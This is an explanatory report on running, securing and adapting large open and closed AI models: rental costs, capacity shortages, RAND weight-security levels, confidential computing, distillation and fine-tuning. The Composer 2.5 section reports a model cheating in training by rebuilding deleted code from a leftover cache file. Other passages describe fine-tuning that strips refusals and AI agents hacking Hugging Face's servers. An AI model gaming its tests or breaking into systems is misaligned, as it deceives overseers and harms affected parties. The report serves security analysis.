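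### Renting one unit

Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the on-demand prices that Nebius, a cloud company specialising in AI, has charged since 1 October 2026: $5.40 an hour for an H200, $8.50 for a B200 and $9.50 for a B300. Running a unit for all 8,760 hours of a year would cost:

| Model and format | Unit | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 8-bit | 16 H200s | $757,000 |
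| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 8 H200s | $378,000 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 4 B200s | $298,000 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 8 B300s | $666,000 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 16 B200s | $1,191,000 |

Prices elsewhere can be higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour on 28 November, which would make the K3 unit about $760,000 a year. Older chips don't necessarily save money. NVIDIA's K3 recipe for H200s uses 32 of them, which rent for about $1.5 million a year.

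Whether this is cheaper than buying from an API depends on the work. For K3, Moonshot charges $0.30 per million cached input tokens, $3 per million for other input and $15 per million for output. It reports that over 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache. At a 90% cache rate, SemiAnalysis's median turn would cost 8.8 cents, with output making up less than a tenth of that.

The comparison should use K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Moonshot released its weights in November 2026 and charges a third less for it than for K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If the price of cached input fell by the same proportion, the turn costs about 5.8 cents, or somewhat more with the separate charge for writing to the cache. The eight B300s cost $76 an hour, so they match Moonshot's price at around 1,300 turns an hour. With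 eight sessions running, each has to finish a turn every 22 seconds, day and night.

That looks possible while people are working. Writing 444 tokens takes about four seconds at vLLM's single-user speed, and most of the prompt should already be in the cache. But a team that works 2,000 hours a year and rents the chips for all 8,760 would have to finish a turn every five seconds in each session, which probably isn't realistic. It could release the chips every evening if it trusted the cloud company to have some free in the morning. It could also run bulk jobs at night, but Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists those at 60% of the normal rate, so running them on the rented chips would save less than it might seem.

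A self-hoster also now needs about 80% more turns per hour to break even than in July, because rent has risen and the API price has fallen. Nebius charged $7.85 for a B300 before October.

Staff can cost more than the chips. Keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes about five full-time people, who cost $1 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. A company that already runs servers around the clock can share these engineers with its other systems, but somebody still has to learn the new software. At launch, K3 ran on vLLM only through prebuilt packages that relied on unfinished versions of other programs. A unit with no spare stops whenever a server fails, and adding a second unit doubles the rent.

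Buying model access through an API doesn't guarantee reliability either. In the forum thread *Frequent "The engine is currently overloaded" errors even during low-traffic hours*, one customer reported that 30–40% of requests to Moonshot's coding service failed. This is one person's estimate, but the reply acknowledged a surge in traffic.

Electricity adds little to the cost at this size. A server with eight B300s draws roughly 14 kilowatts, which costs about $12,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. So unless an organisation can keep the server busy most of the time, it needs a reason other than price to run K3 itself, such as records it can't send to anyone else.

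### From a private server to a mass service

A commercial host can keep its chips busier because its customers work at different hours and on different tasks. CoreWeave, a cloud company, runs each copy of K3 on eight chips and fits up to nine copies in a 72-chip rack. It spreads production services over several racks. At Nebius's B300 price, renting 72 chips would cost about $6 million a year, and renting the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends would cost $5.3 million. That is a lot for a new company to spend before it has customers, but far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

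A host also does not need the developer's help. Umans AI had no partnership with Moonshot, but it served K3 from the day the weights came out because vLLM and SGLang, a similar open-source program, supported the model that day. vLLM's engineers had early access to the design, but any host can use the software they wrote.

Serving hundreds of millions of people takes many more chips, and the number depends heavily on how they use the service. Suppose 200 million people each ask ten questions a day and get 500 tokens in reply to each. That is a trillion tokens a day, or 11.6 million per second. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the service needs about 5,800 chips on average, and perhaps twice that for busy hours. The average load would draw around 10 megawatts, and the chips would rent for about $480 million a year.

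Suppose instead that 1% of those people have a coding agent running at any moment. On SemiAnalysis's eight-chip server, throughput stopped rising at about one session per chip. At that rate, two million simultaneous sessions would need two million chips and 3.5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A well-run service would need fewer chips, because it could spread the model's experts across many chips and move idle conversations to cheaper memory. Even if that cut the number by a factor of ten, running these agents would take far more chips than providing chat to many more people. Demand forecasts based on the number of users, or even on the number of tokens a model writes, can therefore be badly wrong.

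### When demand exceeds the chips

Moonshot nearly ran out of computing capacity within days of launching K3. The model went on sale in the company's own apps and API on 16 July 2026, eleven days before the weights came out. On 19 July Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions. It told users that requests over 48 hours had far exceeded its projections and that its cluster was close to its limit, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* also quotes a post on X in which Moonshot said its GPUs were under strain.

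Moonshot reserved its existing capacity for current subscribers and planned to let in new ones gradually as it added capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI pauses new Kimi subscriptions* (2026). It also split its membership into a general plan and a programming plan. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that the aim was to spread computing power more evenly, which makes sense if a few programmers using agents can use as much as many people chatting.

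Until the weights came out, K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot's own chips limited how many people could use it. By 30 July, six other companies were selling it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between hosts, according to SemiAnalysis. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that open weights turn other companies' computing power into an advantage for the model's developer. The quick arrival of other hosts supports this, at least for customers who buy through an API. The extra hosts didn't make K3 cheaper, since none charged less than Moonshot's $3 and $15, and people who wanted a Kimi subscription still had to wait for Moonshot.

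Such shortages are common after a successful launch. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) reported that DeepSeek stopped letting customers buy API credit in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, its API quotas tightened, and some business customers made commitments and prepayments in the tens of millions of dollars for priority access, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), which relies on a Chinese outlet's unnamed sources. Each shortage may only reflect poor forecasting by the company involved.

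Rental prices are better evidence of a general shortage. Renting a B200 cost 120% more in autumn 2026 than in January, and an H200 160% more, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices and reports a smaller increase for older chips. The median hourly price for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for newer chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The older group includes the H200 but also much weaker chips, which probably explains most of the disagreement about the H200. The weaker chips are little use for a model of K3's size, because a host would need so many to hold it.

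Power may limit data-centre growth more in the United States than in China. Fortune (2026) reports that China's heavy investment in generation and transmission makes it easier to add data centres there, while new ones in the US often meet political resistance. If that is right, Moonshot was probably short of chips rather than electricity.

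## Securing a model that others host or hold

Whoever runs a frontier model has to prevent its weights from being copied and make the running service hard to misuse. Both protections are needed because a thief who has the weights can ignore the service's safeguards, and a paying customer can ask the model for help with a cyberattack without ever having access to the weights. When the developer and the host are different companies, they have to divide this work.

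### Five levels of protection for weights

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with about 30 experts. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

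| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on staff and daily work |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, multifactor login, basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, security staff always available, outside reviews, strict rules for remote work |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, elite outside testers |
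| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on unauthorised devices, integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, personal protection for executives |

Attackers vary widely in ability. RAND estimates in a press release (2024) that, against a victim with only SL1 protection, an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced states have more than an 80% chance.

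Much of the burden of the higher levels is lost convenience. At SL5, for example, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault in the live service. Even without such a rule, Anthropic needed weeks to find its 2025 bugs. RAND's experts disagreed most about these burdensome measures. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. A few thought SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough.

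The experts also argued about limits on outgoing data, which work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. An eight-chip server that produces 2,000 tokens per second per chip sends out roughly 64 kilobytes of text per second. At that rate, a thief would need about nine months to extract a model the size of Kimi K3. But a thousand such servers send out the same amount in about seven hours of legitimate use, so a limit high enough for a popular service does little by itself, and the operator also has to check what is leaving. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes testing whether the model would really have produced each reply, which leaves little room to hide pieces of the weights in the replies. This is meant to slow a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

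### What developers have achieved

Developers rarely publish their security level. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters couldn't verify the report. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said openly that neither was fully at SL3.

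Anthropic's statements are consistent with this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the company admitted in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, a claim that serves its interests and is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or automate AI research. The company won't commit to following that recommendation unilaterally, because it expects less careful competitors to set the pace if careful ones slow down.

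Other developers have promised less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public security commitments. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2 and above.

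The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only weak evidence that no theft had occurred, because national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

SL3 seems achievable with existing methods. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) divides it into 262 controls and estimates that a developer could introduce them within six to twelve months. If that is right, developers that fall short of SL3 have mostly chosen to spend their time and money elsewhere.

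The prospects for SL5 have also improved. RAND considered it impossible in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 buildings that could be built now with proven technology, including data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level. RAND recommends its buildings for national security and emergency response. They would not protect copies of a model in ordinary data centres.

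### More hosts mean more copies and more insiders

Every group of chips that serves a model holds a complete copy of the weights, so a popular model exists in hundreds or thousands of copies. Each new region or host adds more copies, and more technicians, administrators and suppliers with access to the machines. RAND treats less secure copies as a separate route for attackers, because strong protection for one copy is useless if another is less protected.

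If each of *n* sites independently has a chance *p* of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each site hosting a model has an independent 1% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one of thirty sites is breached is 26%. Thirty regions of one cloud aren't independent, because they share software and administrators. A flaw in that software could expose all of them, but the thirtieth region adds less risk than this calculation suggests. A second cloud company, with its own software and staff, probably adds more risk than another region of the first.

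Copies on customers' own premises are even harder to control, because the developer doesn't employ the guards or choose the administrators. In its 2024 report, RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta and Mistral. The leaks began with outside researchers or customers who had received copies from the companies.

Most of the public evidence about custody of closed models sold through large cloud companies concerns Claude. Amazon operates the Bedrock version, so its data centres must hold working copies. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Habryka argued that many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres hold the weights, based on lists of the regions where customers could get Claude. This is probably right in general, though the lists may overstate the number of data centres because a cloud company can accept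 a request in one region and process it in another. The host physically possesses the weights, but Anthropic owns them. Whether the host's staff could read the files depends on arrangements that Anthropic won't discuss.

Habryka thought that executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order their staff to extract the weights, and that Anthropic's policy at the time promised protection against such corporate espionage. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applies the same security standard, ASL-3, in every cloud, but a colleague of his said the policy had excluded this threat since May 2025. That month, Anthropic removed "sophisticated insiders", people with access to systems that process weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. The colleague took the term to include people at cloud companies.

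Habryka estimated that, on that reading, the excluded group would contain 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected. The colleague doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that ASL-3 proved feasible, but this is less reassuring if the standard excludes the people closest to the machines.

A theft ordered by an executive seems unlikely. It would be a serious crime against a major customer, and Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within a year. A bribed technician or a stolen administrator's password is a more ordinary danger, and either could give an attacker some of the same access without any executive's approval.

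### Running a model without being able to read it

Confidential computing is meant to let a host run a model without seeing its weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. A typical arrangement has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the host and keeps the key.
2. The host starts the serving software inside the protected environment.
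3. The chip computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key from the chipmaker. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of software it has approved. If both are right, it sends the decryption key to the protected environment.
5. The weights become readable there, but the host's administrators see only encrypted data.

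The same method can hide customers' prompts from the host. RAND includes confidential computing in SL4. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Habryka cited Anthropic's paper on the subject to argue that most of the recommended protections were still not standard in data centres in late 2025.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. Serving programs are large and change often, and both vLLM and Anthropic's own system have had faults. One serious flaw could be enough to leak the weights. The developer also has to approve every update before the host can use it, which slows repairs. A model spread over 64 chips also needs protection on the links between them. Claude runs on three families of chips, so Anthropic would need a version of the technology for each and would have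 to trust each chipmaker's keys.

Hosts also physically possess the machines, so they can measure how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, and sometimes work out secrets from the results. RAND's SL5 measures against this include adding noise and making every inference take the same time. The second measure would be hard to combine with speculative decoding, which is fast because it spends less time on predictable text. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests dedicated hardware for protecting weights in national security settings where trusted execution environments aren't secure enough.

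Even if the technology worked perfectly, the host could still switch the model off. Hiding prompts would also make misuse harder to detect. The operator could run automatic checks inside the protected environment, but its staff couldn't read a suspicious conversation unless the system released it to them.

### What an operator can do about misuse

Operators usually begin by checking who their customers are and where they live, but these checks are fairly easy to get around. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a researcher in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve, who reached Claude through rented virtual servers and spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic found the case because it monitors how people use its models.

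Many operators also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. These can greatly change what a customer gets. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. A thief who copied the weights wouldn't get those classifiers. The model's training to refuse some requests is stored in the weights, but further training can remove it.

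When monitoring finds misuse, the operator can close the account, improve its filters and warn others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says the company did all of this in cases between December 2025 and August 2026. The report can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed. An operator can also repair a faulty model for every customer at once, or withdraw it, as Amazon did with Fable 5 in June.

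Once weights are public, these safeguards depend on who runs each copy. A company that hosts an open-weight model can check its customers, filter their requests and ban some of them. But banned customers can go to a less careful host, and Kimi K3 had six hosts besides Moonshot within days. The developer can publish a repaired version, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2's template, but cannot make anyone install it. People who run the model on their own machines can leave out every safeguard. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos called the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is true for a determined user with enough chips, but too strong for the many people who use such models through a host.

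Nobody can recall weights once they are public, but authorities can still make a large model harder to find and run. The NTIA, a US government agency, points out that takedown requests may work better on large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Few people could run a model the size of Kimi K3 at home. But a takedown works only where the host obeys the law behind it, and smaller models keep getting better.

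### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and RAND listed it among its 38 routes in 2024. Guards and confidential computing don't prevent it, because answers have to leave the protected environment for the customer to use them.

In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese competitors of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to Qubit, it attributed 151 million interactions between May and July to Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the others accused. The Alibaba figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how much the copying helped. It works out at about 1.6 million interactions a day, less than 0.1% of the traffic of a service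 that answers two billion questions a day. Distillation on that scale might be hard to spot, because it could look like ordinary use if it were spread over enough accounts.

Distillation yields less than theft does. The copier still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it, and can learn only what appears in the original model's answers. The main defences are those operators use against other misuse, such as account checks, request limits and monitoring. Selling access through a partner can weaken these defences. Before Fable 5, Amazon did not share Bedrock customers' prompts with the models' developers, so only Amazon could have noticed a distiller there.

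Ideas about how to train models can also leak, sometimes through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways this can happen. A developer could therefore lose much of its lead even if its weights stayed completely secret.

### Does security favour a few operators?

The need to keep weights secret is the strongest argument for having few operators. A thief needs only one copy, so adding a host can't make the others safer and usually adds risk. The higher security levels also require staff who can find unknown software flaws and who have experience with foreign intelligence agencies, and a small host can't easily afford them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Rosen thinks developers need access to classified threat assessments. A government would presumably be reluctant to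 share these with dozens of companies.

Developers may still have good reason to let others run their models. A hyperscaler may guard its buildings better than a young AI company could, and RAND notes that organisations gain a good deal of protection just by using modern cloud providers. The value of secrecy also varies by model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI safety institute found the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Guarding a closed model's weights may therefore delay the spread of similar hacking capabilities by only a few months, though that could be long enough to fix many of the flaws the model would find.

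Critics reply that a few operators become single points of failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't run on its contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. This happened even though Anthropic had the weights, the staff and a published policy.

Operators can also block the wrong people. After OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, so the staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, similarly argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Both sides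 have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open-weight model, and Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells closed models.

The reply works much better for reliability than for secrecy. If one host fails, customers can move to another, but one careless host is enough to expose the weights. Having more operators also helps both legitimate users and attackers get around safeguards against misuse. Either can go elsewhere when a safeguard stops them, as Hugging Face's investigators could when they were wrongly blocked.

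Using a few well-guarded hosts for the same closed model seems like a reasonable compromise. Customers can switch hosts if one host's servers fail, and only a few new groups of insiders are added. But extra hosts offer little protection against the developer's mistakes, because a bad safeguard or a decision to withdraw the model can affect every host at once. Customers who need protection from these problems have to be able to switch to a different model.

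## Adapting a model one did not build

Adapting another developer's model can mean anything from writing new instructions, which takes an afternoon, to training the model further with more computing than its original training used.

| Means | Access needed | Data | Hardware and skill | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieved documents | An API | The organisation's own documents | No AI chips; people who know the task | The weights |
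| The developer's fine-tuning service | An account with the developer | Examples of good answers | No chips of its own; people who can judge answers | Anything the service doesn't offer, usually including where the model runs |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | The weights | Examples of good answers | One GPU for a small model; an engineer | Much of the model's knowledge |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Tasks with a reliable score | Chips to train and run the model, and places for it to practise; a specialist team | Results on tasks where it never succeeds |
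| Continued pre-training | The weights, preferably from before the final stages of training | Very large amounts of text or code | A large cluster; a specialist team | Most of the architecture |
| Training from scratch | None | A full training collection | The largest clusters; a full research staff | Nothing, in principle |

The first method changes only the prompt. A hospital's application might search its treatment guidelines for passages relevant to a question and send them to the model with the question. If the guidelines change, the next answer can reflect the change. But the model has to process the material again for every request, and some things are hard to put into words. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of the coding company Cursor says that some tools behave in ways a prompt can't describe briefly. Training lets the model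 learn these behaviors through practice.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains and hosts a private version of the model. The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights, but the customer can use only the training methods the developer offers. When launching a rival service, Amazon argued that customising closed models draws on only a small part of what an organisation knows.

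### Low-rank fine-tuning

Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 holds 64 million numbers, and full fine-tuning may adjust all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix *W* alone and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *B* is 8,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 8,000, where 16 is the rank. Each has 128,000 numbers, so there are 256,000 to train, or 0.4% of the 64 million in the full matrix. *A* reduces the 8,000 values entering the matrix to 16, and *B* turns those 16 back into 8,000. The correction can therefore move the output in only 16 independent directions, which is often enough for a new format or a narrow skill but leaves little room for a large body of new knowledge.

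LoRA saves memory because it freezes most of the weights, and a frozen weight takes much less memory than one being trained. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each number it trains, to hold the number at two precisions, the latest adjustment and two running averages. Full fine-tuning of this matrix takes about 1 gigabyte. LoRA needs 128 megabytes for the frozen matrix, at two bytes per number, and 4 megabytes for the correction. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, would take about 16.6 terabytes by the same method, enough to fill 58 of Nvidia's B300 chips, not counting working memory.

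According to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, LoRA can adapt a model in hours on a single high-end GPU. A single GPU can't do this for Kimi K2.5, whose frozen weights alone are too big to fit on one. AI Central also notes that most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so a company that fine-tunes one can't check the original data for bias or copyright problems.

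### Practice and further reading

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which rents out computing for this work, says 16 or 128 attempts per task are typical. Nobody has to write example answers, but if every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model has nothing to learn from.

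Continued pre-training is the better way to add knowledge. It resumes training the model to predict the next token, using a large collection of new text or code. Cassano says this teaches a coding model about software libraries and common patterns, but not how to tell correct code from incorrect code, which it learns from reinforcement learning.

A model can also forget old skills as it learns new ones. Moore (2025) reports in *AWS Nova Forge could be your company's cue* that Matt Garman, who runs AWS, compared late training to learning a language as an adult. Developers usually guard against forgetting by mixing some of the original training data with the new material. Users of open-weight models rarely have that data, and Amazon calls this lack the main weakness of adapting them.

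### Renting the training

Amazon offers Nova Forge, a service that gives customers checkpoints, which are copies of its Nova models saved at different stages of training. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can mix their own data with Amazon's at every stage. AWS recommends early checkpoints, which learn new subjects most readily, for customers with a lot of raw text, and later ones for those with less. Customers can also connect their own scoring programs, such as physics simulators, for reinforcement learning. Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year at launch in December 2025, according to Moore.

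Most of the published evidence comes from Amazon's customers. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, says its adapted version of Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one test of function calls. The test concerned the company's own code, which Claude had presumably never seen, so the result is good evidence for adaptation but not for Nova as a general model.

Tinker, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, is a paid service for training open-weight models. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), the customer writes the training program, and Tinker handles scheduling, GPU allocation and saved checkpoints. Its basic commands include one that computes adjustments to the model's weights and one that applies them. Tinker uses LoRA, so several customers' training jobs can share the same chips. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*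 adds that customers pay by the token and can download their trained models to run elsewhere.

Developers who rent computing power don't need to own a cluster, but they still need good examples and reliable scores. The Decoder reports that Tinker's users can switch to a different base model by changing one piece of text in their code. They then have to run the training again and check the result. Tinker's provider, Thinking Machines, also chooses which models to offer, and by November 2026 LLM Reference listed one of the company's own, Inkling 2 Mini, on the platform.

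### Composer 2.5

The company that makes the code editor Cursor began by selling access to other companies' models. On 18 May 2026 it released Composer 2.5, a coding model that it built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and offers only in its own product. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026.

Cursor had already used K2.5 for Composer 2, released in March. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose this base after testing how well candidates predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information, and after considering how efficiently they would run. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor got access to the model through Fireworks under a commercial agreement.

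Cursor first continued K2.5's pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents have. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two changes for the newer model, the first of which was training on 25 times as many artificial tasks. For some of these, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the program's tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by working out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools, but a less experienced team might have mistaken them for progress.

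The second change addressed small mistakes in long sessions. If Composer called a tool that didn't exist and then made hundreds of good calls, its final score would barely reflect the error. Cursor therefore inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recorded how this changed the model's choice. It then trained the model to make the better choice without the reminder.

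Composer also learns from customers. Cassano says Cursor looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy with an answer and uses them to release an updated model every few hours. This works only once a model is good enough for people to use. The rest of the training data is secret.

Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share of the model's computing at 85%, so Cursor used between five and six times as much as Moonshot had. This is far above the level at which European Union guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right. Cursor doesn't seem to have published what the training cost, but Cassano says the company has tens of thousands of GPUs. At the $7.85 an hour per GPU that Nebius charged before October 2026, renting 10,000 B300s for 30 days would cost about $57 million, though so large a customer would presumably get a discount.

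The open base therefore saved Cursor only a small part of the computing. The larger saving was probably in time, since Cassano thinks learning to pre-train first would have greatly delayed a useful model. Cursor also did not need to find one enormous cluster, because it trained the model in one place while Fireworks ran the practice sessions on smaller clusters in the United States and Europe.

The result was close to the frontier models of the time:

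| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing software problems) | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1 (Cursor's own test), rivals at highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 63 | 67 | 65 |

The first three rows come from Cursor, which used its rivals' self-reported scores for the two public tests. The last row is independent and comes from *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article that also gives an average cost per task of $0.44 for Composer's fast version and $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest effort.

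The gain over the base model is harder to judge. On an earlier version of CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers and was run in Cursor's own harness, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor tested it and 73.0% when Moonshot did. The gain there was therefore either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which K2.5 score is used. Specialisation should produce roughly this pattern, with a larger gain on Cursor's own tasks, but a company with different work can't expect a gain of 25 points from using Composer.

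TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* reports that developers use Composer 2.5 for standard programming and keep the more expensive frontier models for complex questions about a program's design. This is a general description rather than a measurement, but GPT-5.5's 13-point lead over Composer on Terminal-Bench also suggests that Composer wasn't a full substitute for frontier models. Cursor continues to offer models from Anthropic and Google, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

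Sonya Huang, who interviewed Cassano, asked whether specialised models were a losing bet, since larger general models tend to get better at everything, including code. Cassano replied that the big developers also train heavily on code, and that a model's limited capacity goes further if it has only one job. The prices support his argument, but Composer 2.5 came close to the leaders in quality only briefly. By December 2026 an Amazon executive was calling GPT-5.5 part of the previous generation.

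### Weakened safeguards

Undoing a model's training to refuse dangerous requests can take very little work. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a very small amount of fine-tuning that cost less than a dollar. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, though by less. This finding matters more to most companies, because they can damage a model's safeguards without intending to.

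Those models are old, and developers have since had time to improve their services. A developer that hosts the fine-tuned model can screen the training data, test the model and filter its answers. Nova Forge, for example, comes with tools for keeping a customised model within Amazon's safety guidelines. A company that fine-tunes downloaded weights can't rely on the original developer's safety tests and needs to run its own.

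### Which models people build on

Most adaptation starts from a small share of the available models. There were 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, and 1.5% of them, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026). Many of those 44,000 are versions of the same few models. More than 151,000 repositories derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

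Most of these downloads are of models much smaller than frontier models. Among repositories that state a size, models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for about 1%. Automated systems can download the same small model repeatedly, while a host might download Kimi K3 once and serve thousands of customers. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how much people use large models, though they do suggest that few organisations handle a large model's weights themselves.

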